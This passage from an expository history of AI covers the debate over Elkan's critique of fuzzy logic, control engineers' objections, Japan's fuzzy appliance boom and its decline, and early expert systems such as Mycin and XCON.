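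The same mismatch appears whenever B's degree is greater than A's and less than 1 minus A's. If the equivalence must hold for all statements, it must also hold when A and B are exchanged or either is replaced with its negation, which rules out further combinations. B must then have either the same degree as A or 1 minus that degree. If any statement is completely true, every statement must therefore have a degree of 1 or 0.

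Most of the replies accepted the mathematics but rejected the demand for classical equivalence. Dubois, Prade and Smets wrote that nobody had seriously proposed such equivalence, apart from a few mistaken attempts in a literature of more than 10,000 papers. Zadeh traced the mismatch to the law of excluded middle, "B or not B", which fuzzy logic gives up on purpose. The second statement can be rewritten as "(B or not A) and (B or not B)". When B is 0.5, "B or not B" is also only 0.5, which lowers the whole statement from 0.7 to 0.5.

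Dubois and Prade had published a similar result in 1988, so Elkan's was not entirely new either. George Klir and Bo Yuan, of the State University of New York at Binghamton, called it "absurd" to add an outside requirement to a system and then blame the system for the consequences. They also claimed that the proof needed eight equivalences and Elkan had stated only one. Elkan answered that A and B stood for any statements, including negations, and on that reading the proof is sound.

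Elkan had conceded in the article that the collapse disappears if one accepts only the equivalences that follow from min, max and 1 − x, but he thought these were too few for much reasoning. Enrique Ruspini, of SRI International, listed many that survive, including double negation and the rules for multiplying out "and" and "or". Elkan's better defence was that programmers often rewrite rules to make them run faster, and could easily change what a program does by replacing the first form of "if A, then B" with the second.

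The theorem therefore limits what one can do with fuzzy statements, but it doesn't show that fuzzy logic contradicts itself. Keeping both intermediate degrees of truth and Zadeh's three rules requires giving up some of the equivalences of classical logic. This doesn't affect the fan, because its controller never rewrites its rules in equivalent forms or uses one conclusion to derive another.

### What made the controllers work?

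This absence of long reasoning was central to Elkan's explanation of the products. He accepted that fuzzy controllers worked, and cited evidence that one of them overshot its target less and settled down faster than its rival. But he found that almost all the controllers in use had the same simple design:

- They had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20.
- No rule used the conclusion of another rule.
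- Rules went straight from sensor readings to settings, without a model of how the machine worked.
- Engineers or learning programs adjusted the numbers by trial until the controller performed well.
- The rules used fuzzy operators, usually min and max.

Elkan thought the first four features explained the success and the fifth was optional. A designer who sees a complex system perform badly usually cannot tell which part to change. With a dozen independent rules, it is much easier to find the one responsible, and small changes to its numbers produce small changes in behaviour. Other rule-based methods that used numbers could offer the same advantages, and Elkan cited work by Claude Sammut and Donald Michie on controlling a simulated spacecraft. Michie's Edinburgh laboratory had been the target of the Lighthill report.

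If fuzzy logic were a good general method of reasoning, expert systems would probably use it, not just controllers. Elkan searched the abstracts of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988, drawn from two databases, and found no expert system in real use that reasoned mainly with fuzzy logic. At a 1993 conference on practical applications of AI, three of the sixteen deployed systems used fuzzy sets, but none used the fuzzy operators to reason about uncertainty.

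A search of abstracts could miss systems that companies kept secret, as Nader Vadiee and Mohammad Jamshidi of the University of New Mexico pointed out. Three of the replies named counterexamples, and Elkan looked them up:

| System named in the replies | What Elkan found |
|---|---|
| Cadiag-2, for medical diagnosis | In clinical trials |
| Taiger | No claim that anyone had put it to use |
| RUM | A development tool; its one published application was a prototype |
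| OPAL, for scheduling factory work | Described as under development |
| Milord | A shell for building expert systems, which later switched to a different logic |
| FRIL | A programming language |
| A Japanese system for trading securities | Tested only |
| A system for choosing methods of oil recovery | Built with a shell that did not use fuzzy logic |

He could not obtain two other papers that Zadeh cited, on acupuncture and road maintenance, so the check was incomplete. It is still stronger evidence than the database search, because people who knew the field well had named their best examples and hardly any were demonstrably in use.

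Elkan explained the gap by saying that fixed rules such as min ignore what the statements are about. He imagined a melon with evidence of strength 0.5 that it is red inside and of strength 0.8 that it is green outside. The min rule gives 0.5 for its being a watermelon, but Elkan thought the number should be higher because the two observations support each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that probability theory would not give more than 0.5 either. They were right about this example, because Elkan had defined a watermelon as anything that is both red inside and green outside. Expert systems that did not use fuzzy logic also depended more on their knowledge of the subject than on their method of combining numbers. B. Chandrasekaran, who had foreseen an "AI dusk" in 1984, recalled an experiment in which researchers made the certainty numbers in Mycin's rules much coarser and the program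 diagnosed infections just as well.

Several replies disputed that the fifth feature was optional. Hamid Berenji, who worked on fuzzy control at NASA's Ames Research Center, argued that controllers needed few rules because the rules were fuzzy. Each one covers a wide range of conditions, and the controller fills the gaps by blending neighbouring rules, as the fan does between 25°C and 30°C. Berenji also mentioned more complex controllers, including Sugeno's for a helicopter, in which one level of rules fed the next. Mamdani pointed out that changing one setting of a PID controller alters its behaviour under all conditions, whereas an engineer can change a fuzzy rule for one set of conditions and leave the rest alone.

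Elkan accepted that blending was an important advantage, but doubted that it could reduce the number of rules by much more than a factor of ten. The number of rules still grows very fast as inputs are added. With five classes for each input and a rule for every combination, two inputs need 25 rules and six need 15,625. Some supporters of fuzzy logic had stressed a proof that fuzzy controllers can approximate any smooth relation between inputs and outputs. Elkan replied that polynomials and neural networks can too.

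The two sides were closer on the role of the logic itself than their tone suggests. Zadeh distinguished between "fuzzy logic" in the narrow sense, a system of reasoning with degrees of truth, and in the wide sense, everything built on fuzzy sets. He wrote that the narrow kind plays "a very minor role" in fuzzy control. Klir and Yuan said much the same about the simple controllers on the market. Jeff Pelletier, a philosopher and logician at the University of Alberta who liked his own fuzzy camera, thought that a logic with a limited number of truth values could do everything these products needed.

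Mamdani objected to the idea of a paradox. Digital circuits use Boolean logic, but their success does not prove that George Boole was right about human thought. Likewise, the success of fuzzy controllers could neither support nor refute fuzzy logic as a theory of reasoning. This was a fair answer to Elkan's title, but it also meant that supporters could not cite the products as evidence for the theory.

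In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk later rejected Elkan's distinction between controllers and expert systems. Gaines and Shaw lend this objection some support, since they count the steam-engine controller among the first expert systems. But this does not explain why Elkan could find so few fuzzy programs doing diagnosis or design. Serchuk also held that even after refuting Elkan, supporters of fuzzy logic still had to show why anyone should use it to model vagueness and uncertainty.

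### The control engineers' objections

Control engineers asked what else had changed when a product became "fuzzy". Danny Abramovitch, who worked on disk drives at Hewlett-Packard, had looked into fuzzy control for a project and decided against it. He explained why in a talk at a seminar on soft computing, Zadeh's umbrella term for fuzzy logic, neural networks and related methods. In *Some Crisp Thoughts on Fuzzy Logic* (1994), he concluded that critics underrated the usefulness of fuzzy control and supporters overrated it.

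Abramovitch's first concern was the sampling rate, which is how many times per second a controller measures and responds. A controller that samples often enough can work with a crude rule, because it corrects each error before it has time to grow. He compared this to estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, which works well if the rectangles are narrow enough. He had yet to see a paper on fuzzy control that gave the sampling rate, so readers could not tell whether the controllers worked well because of their fuzzy rules or their fast sampling.

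Many fuzzy products also had sensors that their predecessors lacked. Some of the washing machines measured how dirty the water was, and any controller with that information could have adjusted the wash. Abramovitch compared this to a potato that takes an hour to bake in a conventional oven and ten minutes in a microwave oven with a fuzzy controller, where the potato cooks faster because of the microwave oven, not the fuzzy logic.

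Whirlpool won a $30 million contest with a refrigerator that used 29% less energy than the 1993 US standard allowed, and people cited it as a success for fuzzy logic. Abramovitch found that the company had started from a model already 20% below the standard. One of its engineers put the saving from fuzzy logic at about 3.5% in some cases, a real but small part of the 29%.

The comparisons with conventional control were often weak as well. Supporters said fuzzy logic was better for nonlinear systems, in which doubling the input may not double the effect. But they usually compared it with a PID controller designed for a linear system rather than a conventional method made for nonlinear ones. Abramovitch proposed a fairer test, in which both controllers would use the same machine, sensors, sampling rate and processor, and only the program would differ. He had never seen anyone publish such a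 test.

The argument was still going in December 1998, when Zadeh debated the control theorist Michael Athans at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. The two were old friends, and Zadeh had served on Athans's thesis committee. Abramovitch (1999), who was in the audience, described the debate in *Some Crisp Thoughts on the Fuzzy versus Conventional Control Debate*.

Athans kept to problems that both methods could handle. He said that Mamdani-type controllers were good only for "toy" problems, and that without an explicit model of the machine one could say little about their stability. He added that they copied human operators, who are often poor controllers, which is why people had developed control theory. He likened using fuzzy logic to improve conventional control to having a donkey push a Ferrari. Takagi-Sugeno controllers could blend several conventional designs, but he thought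 that older ways of switching between designs worked better.

Zadeh did not dispute that a sophisticated conventional controller could outperform a fuzzy one on such problems. He talked about tasks for which engineers had no good equations, such as parking a car, and presented fuzzy control as an addition to conventional methods. When the Swedish control theorist Karl Åström asked whether one could design a controller without a model, Zadeh answered that the model was in the designer's head. He also agreed with Gene Franklin of Stanford that fuzzy control was in one sense like a programming language, a way of writing down a strategy that somebody already had. Zadeh pointed several times to the growing number of papers and books on the subject, which showed that it was popular but did not answer Athans's technical points.

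Abramovitch thought Athans was right about performance but had missed why the products sold. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners had previously run without feedback, meaning they did not measure results and adjust to them. Adding even simple feedback improved them a great deal, and buyers would rarely notice the further 10–20% that an optimal controller might gain. Conventional control engineers had mostly ignored such products, so engineers who used fuzzy logic had the market to themselves.

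### How much credit does fuzzy logic deserve?

Fuzzy logic's supporters made a good case that overlapping rules help engineers quickly turn an operator's knowledge into a smooth controller with few rules. Elkan accepted this advantage. Abramovitch argued that the causes of success were not specific to fuzzy logic, with the single exception of blending. But the supporters did not show that products needed a logic of partial truth. In the fan controller, every speed in the table would stay the same if 0.8 and 0.1 were called "weights" instead of "degrees of truth".

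The critics showed that cheap sensors, fast processors and added feedback could account for much of the improvement, but they rarely measured how much, and the Whirlpool figure covers only one refrigerator. Without tests like those Abramovitch proposed, nobody could say how the same washing machine would have performed with the same sensors and an ordinary program.

Since the method did not depend on the theory behind its name, a company could easily sell it under a different name. Elkan noted that Honda's brochures called the fuzzy controller in the 1994 Accord's automatic transmission "grade logic", and he took this as a sign of resistance to fuzzy logic. Ronald Yager, a fuzzy-set researcher at Iona College, replied that "fuzzy" is not a word that sells cars. Honda chose the new name while industrial interest in fuzzy control was growing, so a shortage of money does not explain the choice.

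## Why did fuzzy logic boom in Japan, and what became of it?

Matsushita, which owned the Panasonic brand, had printed the word "fuzzy" on the front of a washing machine and built an advertising campaign around it four years before Honda avoided the word. Japanese shoppers paid extra for fuzzy goods for a few years, and then the fashion passed, but researchers kept publishing more and more papers on fuzzy logic. The fashion and the method need separate histories because a loss of money could have hurt one without hurting the other.

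### Study groups and two early companies

Zadeh's idea reached Japan soon after 1965 but attracted few people. Hirota's *Industrial Applications and Education on Fuzzy Systems in Japan* describes a Tokyo study group with fewer than 100 members that met almost every month. The Japan Society for Fuzzy Theory and Intelligent Informatics' *Introducing Our Society* (2022) dates this group to 1972 and a later one around Osaka to 1980. Most members were academics with small state grants. Company engineers generally ignored the subject, and some scientists were openly "anti-fuzzy".

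In 1985 the two groups merged into the Japanese chapter of the International Fuzzy Systems Association. The association's fees were high and the chapter began with about 50 members, so the chapter introduced a cheap membership at 2,000 yen a year (about $14) and opened its meetings to everyone. After meetings, most of the participants went to a pub to argue about what had been fuzzy in the talks.

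Fuji Electric and Hitachi started work on fuzzy control in about 1980. Fuji Electric's engineers wanted to automate water purification, in which operators add chemicals and see the result only a few hours later. A newcomer usually needed more than five years to master the job, and no reasonable set of equations described the process. After more than three years of work, the engineers used only ten fuzzy rules to match the expert operators in a trial at Akita. In 1985 the company began selling Japan's first general-purpose fuzzy controller.

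### The Sendai subway

Hitachi wanted to improve automatic train driving. It had already automated trains on the Sapporo subway with a PID controller, but they performed worse than trains with skilled drivers. Hitachi's engineers compared stopping precision, energy use, running time, passenger comfort and how closely the train followed an expert's speed curve. Adjusting the PID controller did not close the gap. The engineers eventually decided that the essential difference was that good drivers predict what comes next.

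The PID controller made the train follow a fixed speed pattern, which required frequent changes of power and braking. The fuzzy controller predicted the speed and stopping point that each available power and brake setting would produce. It then used fuzzy rules to judge the predictions for safety, comfort, energy use, running time and stopping accuracy, and chose a setting.

Hitachi tested the system in Sapporo, but passengers first used it on a new line in Sendai, which opened in July 1987. Officials had wanted thorough proof that it was safe. Togai (1990), whose company sold fuzzy technology, listed in workshop slides 300,000 simulations and 3,000 runs with empty trains before the government gave permission. Togai also claimed the fuzzy trains stopped three times as accurately, changed power settings half as often and used 10% less power. George Klir, who later defended fuzzy logic against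 Elkan, visited Japan in February 1991 and reported similar results. Kahaner and Klir (1991) wrote in *Kahaner Report* that the trains stopped within 7 cm of the chosen point.

These figures come from people who favoured the method, but Hitachi's system clearly worked. Fuzziness may not have been the reason, because the new controller differed from the old one both in predicting the results of its actions and in judging them by fuzzy rules. A fair test would have compared it with a conventional controller that also made predictions.

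Engineers elsewhere were impressed all the same. More than 30 fuzzy researchers organised an international congress in Tokyo in 1987 at their own expense and invited science journalists to it. Hirota gives these totals for industrial applications in Japan:

| Date | Applications |
|---|---|
| August 1986 | 20 |
| June 1987 | 50 |
| March 1988 | 86 |
| August 1988 | 100 |
| March 1989 | 124 |
| About 1992 | More than 200 |

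Many Japanese applications of fuzzy logic controlled industrial processes that skilled people could run well but conventional controllers could not. Toshiba used it to run the fans in road tunnels, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries used it to spread rubbish evenly in incinerators. Hirota's figures show how quickly interest spread, but Hirota was one of the method's promoters and does not say how widely each application was used.

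### The government's laboratory

The Japanese government joined in after these industrial successes. Its Science and Technology Agency began asking about a national project in late 1987, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced its plans the next spring. Both projects started in 1989. MITI's project was the Laboratory for International Fuzzy Engineering Research (LIFE) in Yokohama, which had a budget of 5 billion yen over six years.

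Kahaner and Klir put LIFE's budget at about $40 million, from MITI and 48 companies. This roughly matches the 5 billion yen in Hirota's article, which was about $35 million at the article's exchange rate. The accounts differ more on the agency's five-year project, for which Hirota gives 1.2 billion yen, or more than $8 million, and Kahaner and Klir give about $4 million. Even LIFE was small for its time, with a budget about a twentieth of the sum usually cited for MITI's Fifth Generation project.

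LIFE's 25 or so researchers, many of them on loan from member companies, aimed to do much more than control machines. One group wanted to forecast exchange rates from statistics and written news. Another hoped to build a home robot that could see, understand ordinary language and work out what its owner wanted. A third worked on a computer for fuzzy information and a "shell", a ready-made framework for building fuzzy expert systems. In 1993 and 1994, Elkan found that hardly any fuzzy programs for this kind of reasoning were in practical use.

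### The washing machine

Matsushita engineers had taken up fuzzy logic in about 1985, with little support from their managers. Three of them tell the story in *Fuzzy Home Appliances and Neuro-Fuzzy Home Appliances Produced by Matsushita Electric Industrial* (Fujiwara, Wakami and Hayashi, 2018). Yoshihiro Fujiwara, a laboratory director, travelled to Sendai to ride the subway and came back determined to put the method into household appliances. To win over executives, the team showed them a machine that swung a hanging rod upright and balanced it. Nine rough rules controlled the swing, and a PID controller took over near the top. Isao Hayashi had written the rules in about a week and was astonished when they worked.

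Earlier machines had set the washing time by the amount of laundry. The new one also shone infrared light through the water to measure how cloudy it became. Moving water removes mud quickly, but grease comes off slowly because the detergent has to act first. So the time the water took to stop getting cloudier indicated the kind of dirt, and the final cloudiness indicated how much there was. The machine used six rules to turn these two measurements into a washing time. For example, if the water kept getting cloudier for a long time and ended up very cloudy, the machine washed for much longer.

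The ordinary chips in household appliances were too slow to work through the rules during a wash, and a faster chip would have cost too much. Matsushita's semiconductor division declined to develop a new one because the method had no track record. So the engineers calculated the washing times in advance and stored them in a table for the machine to look up. They worried about whether they could still call this fuzzy control, but Zadeh assured them that it was "splendid fuzzy control".

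Zadeh's answer reasonably describes how the engineers had designed the machine. But the machine itself did no fuzzy reasoning, and another method, or trial and error, could have produced the same table. This and the new light sensor support Abramovitch's suspicion that fuzzy logic received credit for improvements that had other causes. The engineers themselves argued that the method let them use the know-how of each product's specialists almost directly.

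Matsushita put the "Beloved Wife Day Fuzzy" on sale on 1 February 1990 and advertised it on television with a famous actress. Other companies already sold fuzzy air conditioners and cameras, but according to Hirota most buyers had not noticed that these used fuzzy logic. Few Japanese people knew the English word "fuzzy", so Matsushita explained that it meant something clever, to keep customers from thinking the machine was stupid. Rival companies brought out fuzzy vacuum cleaners, rice cookers and refrigerators within the year. "Fuzzy" won a gold prize in a national competition for new words, and most of the appliance makers earned large profits from fuzzy products in 1991.

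Some companies used the word "fuzzy" to sell goods that had nothing to do with fuzzy theory, and consumer groups complained. Engineers and publicity managers from the appliance makers then agreed on a technical standard that products had to meet to be called fuzzy, and on a single Japanese spelling of the word. Fujiwara and colleagues believe this restored order, but they do not say what the standard required.

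American researchers had done much of the early theoretical work, but Time magazine reported that this "oddball approach" had succeeded in Japan. One reason was probably that Japanese researchers had focused much more on applications than their colleagues elsewhere, as Klir noted. The economy also helped, because sensors and development costs made fuzzy appliances expensive, and many Japanese households could afford them in 1990. Fujiwara and colleagues call fuzzy theory a child of the bubble economy, and suggest that if it had arrived five years later, appliances with neural networks might have taken its place.

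### A forecast of ten billion dollars

Tech Monitor reported that the American firm Market Intelligence Research valued the world market for neural networks and fuzzy logic at just over $300 million in 1991 and expected it to reach nearly $10 billion by 1998. The article described the two techniques as the most promising successors to knowledge-based systems, a broader name for expert systems. It called the failure of knowledge-based systems one of the computer industry's biggest disappointments of the 1980s.

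The firm thought the two markets were about equal in 1991 and predicted annual growth of 76% for fuzzy logic and 46% for neural networks. At those rates, markets of $150 million each would grow to about $7.8 billion for fuzzy logic and $2.1 billion for neural networks in 1998. The total fits the headline figure, but the firm also expected neural networks to regain first place in the mid-1990s. If "first place" meant the larger market, that prediction contradicts the growth rates.

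The right figure for 1998 is hard to determine because a table of washing times has no price of its own. One could count the whole washing machine, the chip or nothing at all. Patents give an indirect check. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, describes the rate of fuzzy logic filings as steady since the late 1980s, with no surge in the 1990s (WIPO, 2019). That is difficult to reconcile with a market that grew more than fiftyfold in seven years.

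### Borrowed names

People who worked on fuzzy logic often described it using whatever other term was popular. In 1985, at the height of the expert-system boom, Gaines and Shaw presented the steam-engine controller as one of the first expert systems. Its inventors had not called it that in 1974, and Gaines and Shaw acknowledge that people noticed the connection only later. The description was still fair, because the controller's rules came from human expertise.

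Other borrowings from AI were looser. Togai's slides of November 1990 repeated the slogan "Artificial intelligence on a chip" every few pages, above diagrams of air conditioners, gearboxes and brakes. Kahaner and Klir report that people in Japan usually described the planned fuzzy hardware as part of the "sixth generation computer", a name that implied an advance on MITI's Fifth Generation. Zadeh suggested that Matsushita sell its appliances as "Hi-MIQ", for "high machine IQ", but the company did not use the name.

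"Neuro-fuzzy" had a technical reason behind it. Matsushita's product divisions had skilled specialists, but interviews and questionnaires failed to turn their know-how into rules, a problem that builders of expert systems also had. In 1991 Matsushita's washing machine began to take account of five factors, including the amount of laundry and how well the detergent had dissolved. Choosing the membership functions by hand became very difficult, so the engineers looked for a way to learn them from data.

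The team's first design, which combined neural networks with fuzzy rules, was well known among researchers but needed too much memory for an appliance. They replaced it with a simpler method that adjusted the curves step by step to reduce the error, as in neural network training. Some washing machines also contained small neural networks. One had three inputs, seven units in the middle and one output, and the engineers trained it on 192 examples to estimate how easily the dirt would come off. In other cases only the training method came from neural networks, and the finished controller was an ordinary fuzzy one. Matsushita used the name "neuro-fuzzy" for both.

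Sanyo joined in in March 1991 with a fan that used fuzzy rules and a neural network to locate its remote control and blow air towards the person holding it. By then, after little more than a year, appliance makers had begun to add a newer word to "fuzzy". Later in the 1990s, neural networks and then genetic algorithms, which improve solutions through a process modelled on evolution, attracted public attention.

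### Soft computing and computational intelligence

Researchers also combined these methods, and Zadeh called the combination "soft computing". Hiroshi Nakajima, who was the society's president, explains in *Introduction to Japan Society for Fuzzy Theory and Intelligent Informatics* (2025) that "hard" computing allows only the values 0 and 1, whereas soft computing also uses the values in between. Nakajima adds that fuzzy logic cannot learn by itself but combines easily with methods that can. The new name therefore described a real change in what researchers were doing. It also gave fuzzy logic a place beside neural networks, which were becoming more popular.

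A rival name for much the same methods, "computational intelligence", gained ground within the IEEE, the large engineering society that published the debate about Elkan's article. The IEEE's Neural Networks Council asked to become the "Council on Computational Intelligence", but the parent organisation refused. The IEEE Neural Networks Council's *President's Message* (1993) called this the year's biggest disappointment, since the council was already active in every area that the name covered. The call for papers preserved by IEEE CIS shows that the council's members used the name anyway for a world congress in 1994.

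The council became the Neural Networks Society in 2002 and the Computational Intelligence Society in 2004, according to IEEE's profile of the organisation, *Computational Intelligence Society*. Marks (2010), in *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Roots*, dates the second change to 2003. According to IEEE's profile, the society dropped "neural networks" from its name because fuzzy logic and evolutionary methods had become full parts of the society too. Fuzzy logic researchers gained recognition from the change, since "fuzzy" had never been in the name.

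The Japanese society was founded in 1989 as the Japan Society for Fuzzy Theory and Systems and took its present name in January 2003, dropping "Systems" and adding "Intelligent Informatics". It says it changed the name because its work had widened to include expert systems, genetic algorithms, neural networks and chaos theory. The society probably wasn't trying to escape an unfashionable word, since it kept "Fuzzy" in its title, though an official explanation might leave out an embarrassing motive.

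### What the counts show

Papers on fuzzy logic became much more common after the appliance boom. Radu, Radu and colleagues (2021), in *Bibliometric Analysis of Fuzzy Logic Research in International Scientific Databases*, searched the Web of Science, a large index of research, for publications in English:

| Period | Publications on "fuzzy" topics | Publications on "fuzzy logic" |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1990 | 2,713 | 202 |
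| 1991–2000 | 18,418 | 7,503 |
| 2001–2010 | 45,027 | 17,806 |
| 2011–2020 | 74,836 | 31,399 |

The yearly number of "fuzzy logic" papers peaked at 3,960 in 2018. In 1985, Gaines and Shaw fitted a growth curve to the early literature and estimated that it would level off at about 300 papers a year, though they warned that small changes in the data could greatly alter such estimates. Papers on all fuzzy topics averaged about 7,500 a year from 2011 to 2020.

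Part of this growth occurred simply because there were more scientists and the index added more journals. Merigó, Gil-Lafuente and Yager allowed for this in *An overview of fuzzy research with bibliometric indicators* (2015) by calculating fuzzy papers as a share of everything in the index, and found that the share had risen too. But their totals are much higher than those of Radu and colleagues, with 11,000 publications for 2009 alone against an average of about 4,500 a year for that decade. Both teams searched for "fuzzy" in the same index, so the filters must matter a great deal, and the upward trend is more reliable than any single number.

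Counting papers that contain the word "fuzzy" can also give a total that is too low or too high. Some papers use fuzzy methods without the word, especially now that much of the work belongs to soft computing, so the count misses them. It also includes papers that use the word in another sense, or that mention fuzzy logic in the summary but rely mainly on something else. Merigó and colleagues assumed that these errors roughly cancel out, and supported this by pointing out that more than 90% of the papers in two leading fuzzy journals contain the word. But authors in those journals have a strong reason to use it, so the figure is weak evidence about papers published elsewhere.

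WIPO treats fuzzy logic as one of the main kinds of AI technique, alongside machine learning and logic programming (a category that consists almost entirely of expert systems). It searched patents by official classification codes as well as keywords, so its counts depend less on a single word. Fuzzy logic filings grew by an average of 16% a year from 2013 to 2016, and WIPO puts them at between 1,500 and 2,000 in 2015 and 2016. Machine learning filings grew by 28% a year and made up 89% of all patents that mentioned an AI technique. Fuzzy logic's share of AI filings therefore shrank even as the number of filings grew.

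The Japanese society's membership, by contrast, fell from 2,000 individuals and 115 companies in July 1992 to 600 individuals and 4 companies in March 2024. Its annual symposium drew 450 people in 1992 and, according to Oda (2003), in *Special Issue on Selected Papers FSS2002*, just over 320 in 2002. Almost all the companies left, but many academics stayed. The worldwide growth in papers must have come largely from outside Japan, and Merigó and colleagues report a substantial increase in Asian countries.

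### Is fuzzy control still in use?

Papers and patents do not prove that anyone still uses fuzzy logic in products, and good evidence from recent years is scarce. Nakajima's 2025 article lists washing machines, blood-pressure monitors, lifts and many other products, but these date from the boom around 1990. An outsider also couldn't tell whether fuzzy logic was behind a product that reads its settings from a table, as Matsushita's washing machine did, because the table wouldn't show how the designers had worked out the numbers.

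Even in Sendai, Hitachi's fuzzy method may not have survived the replacement of the original trains. The Sendai City Transportation Bureau's *安全とサービスの両輪で未来へ* (2026), a history of the city's transport, records that new trains entered service on the 1987 line in October 2024. Sendai's subway trains still normally drive themselves from one station to the next, according to the bureau's *地下鉄東西線のオーバーランについて* (2024), an apology for a train on the city's other line that overshot a platform by 30 metres while its driver was practising manual control. But automatic driving does not require fuzzy logic, so this does not show that Hitachi's method is still in use.

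Research applications are easier to find. Junji Nishino of the University of Electro-Communications (UEC) in Tokyo used fuzzy logic to judge the state of play in simulated robot football, according to UEC's *Inexpensive Design and Control of Complex Systems with Fuzzy Logic* (2015). The university's profile of Nishino, a self-described "fuzzy evangelist", attributes the fading excitement about fuzzy logic to cheaper computing and better mathematical models, which had made it affordable to design complex systems without it.

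### Did the money run out?

Public funding fell when LIFE closed in 1995, but it closed at the end of the six-year term its founders had planned. *International Joint Conference of the Fourth IEEE International Conference on Fuzzy Systems* (IEEE Neural Networks Council, 1995) still lists LIFE as a sponsor, with MITI's support, of a meeting in Yokohama that March. *The legacy of LIFE* (Sugeno, Ralescu and colleagues, 2005) records that former members met ten years later to discuss what LIFE had left behind. Fujiwara and colleagues praise LIFE for bringing rival companies together, but do not name a product that came out of it.

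Some state funding continued. *Fuzzy Inference and Application to Industrial Engineering*, an entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, shows 4.9 million yen for a university project from 1994 to 1996. That was far less than LIFE's average of more than 800 million yen a year, so the laboratory's closure may well have affected researchers who had depended on it. But MITI and the companies let the laboratory close about four years after the appliance boom had peaked, too late to have caused the fashion to fade.

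A fall in private spending is a more plausible cause. Japan's bubble economy collapsed in the early 1990s, and households with less to spend had less reason to pay extra for a rice cooker with fuzzy logic. The society also lost almost all its company members, which suggests that firms stopped investing in fuzzy logic as a subject of its own. Without yearly figures for the firms' spending, it is impossible to tell how much of this was due to the economy rather than to cheaper computers or the appeal of newer methods.

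The American AI winter explains even less. Fuzzy appliances were most popular in 1990 and 1991, three or four years after the Lisp machine market collapsed. If anything, disappointment with expert systems made fuzzy logic more attractive as a successor. The name changes did not follow a loss of money either, since Matsushita and Sanyo were already selling "neuro" appliances in 1991, when fuzzy products were still highly profitable.

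## What became of expert systems?

Expert systems come closer than fuzzy logic to the common story of a technique abandoned when a boom ended. Companies switched off many of them in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the best-known firms selling tools to build them eventually disappeared. But the name also referred to a way of reasoning with rules, which fared much better than the programs or the trade in tools.

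### How an expert system reasons

An expert system stores its if-then rules separately from its inference engine, a general program that applies the rules to draw conclusions. People can therefore correct a rule without rewriting the program, or use the same engine with rules about another subject.

Suppose a garage uses these three rules:

1. If the engine will not turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
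2. If the battery is flat and less than two years old, the alternator is faulty.
3. If the alternator is faulty, the car needs a day in the workshop.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. A mechanic enters that the engine will not turn over, the headlights are dim and the battery is a year old. The program applies the first rule and adds the conclusion that the battery is flat. This completes the conditions of the second rule, so the program adds that the alternator is faulty. It then concludes from the third rule that the car needs a day in the workshop.

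Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether the car needs a day in the workshop. The inference engine finds that the third rule could answer it, so it has to establish whether the alternator is faulty. This leads it back to the second rule and then to the first. It prompts the mechanic for information about the car's engine and headlights only after reaching the first rule. If the headlights are bright, it stops without requesting the battery's age.

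Forward chaining suits problems where all the facts are available at the start and the answer could take many forms. Backward chaining is better when there are only a few possible answers and collecting every fact would take too long. In both cases the program can list the rules that led to its answer, so a specialist can check them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) counts this among the great strengths of expert systems. Elkan found that fuzzy controllers almost never chained rules.

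### Mycin's certainty factors

Edward Shortliffe began work on Mycin at Stanford in 1972 to help doctors diagnose infections and choose treatments, according to *Computing in the Life Sciences* (2024). Mycin worked mainly by backward chaining. Medical rules are rarely certain, so it gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

Suppose one rule supports a diagnosis with a certainty of 0.6 and another supports it with 0.5. Adding the two would give 1.1, which is more than complete certainty. In Mycin, the second rule instead closed half of the gap between 0.6 and 1:

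0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The order of the rules does not change the result, and a third rule with a certainty of 0.5 would raise the combined certainty to 0.9. Under fuzzy logic's max rule, it would stay at 0.6 no matter how many weaker rules agreed.

This method treats every rule as separate evidence. If both rules depend on the same laboratory test, the doctor has only one piece of evidence, and 0.8 is too high. The exact numbers may not have mattered much in practice, since Mycin did just as well with coarser ones in the experiment that Chandrasekaran recalled.

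Getting the rules right was harder. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, a University of Calgary course page, it was difficult to find which rule had caused a mistake, so researchers added a second expert system, Teiresias, which explained Mycin's decisions and helped doctors correct its rules. The Stanford group also took out the medical rules and kept the engine as Emycin, a shell for building expert systems on other subjects.

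### XCON at Digital Equipment

The best-known commercial expert system checked and completed orders for computers. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX-11/780 with a wide choice of parts, and a typical machine had about 90 of them, including cabinets, disk drives and cables. Some customers ordered parts that would not work together or left out essential ones, so technical editors had to check the orders, which held up production. Digital had repeatedly tried and failed to automate this work, according to Polit, a company engineer, in *R1 And Beyond*.

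John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who later argued on the 1984 panel that disappointed customers would not desert AI, started on the problem in December 1978. The program, which Digital called XCON, developed in two stages of about four months each (McDermott, 1980, *R1*). McDermott first spent five or six days learning the basics from specialists, studied two manuals and wrote fewer than 200 rules about configuring computers. These could handle only the simplest orders. Specialists then pointed out the program's mistakes, and he corrected the rules responsible or split them in two. This almost tripled the program's knowledge of the subject.

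XCON used forward chaining. At each step it found every rule whose conditions matched the partly finished configuration and carried out one of them. One rule covered a disk drive that could connect to two controllers. If the drive was still unassigned and two suitable controllers were free, XCON assigned it to both. The rules were specific enough that XCON rarely had to undo a choice, so it mostly avoided the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had considered fatal to AI.

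In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott's team corrected the rules, XCON configured all 50 orders correctly. This showed that the corrections worked, but not how the program would do on new orders. By June 1980, it had configured more than 500 further orders for Digital.

McDermott gives XCON 772 rules in June 1980, of which 480 were about configuring computers and the rest were more general. Histories usually say that it began with 480. Digital's staff took about a year to learn to maintain the program, with a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, and by then it had about 1,000 rules. Polit put the number at 2,500 in 1984. By 1987 there were about 6,200, and about half of them changed every year.

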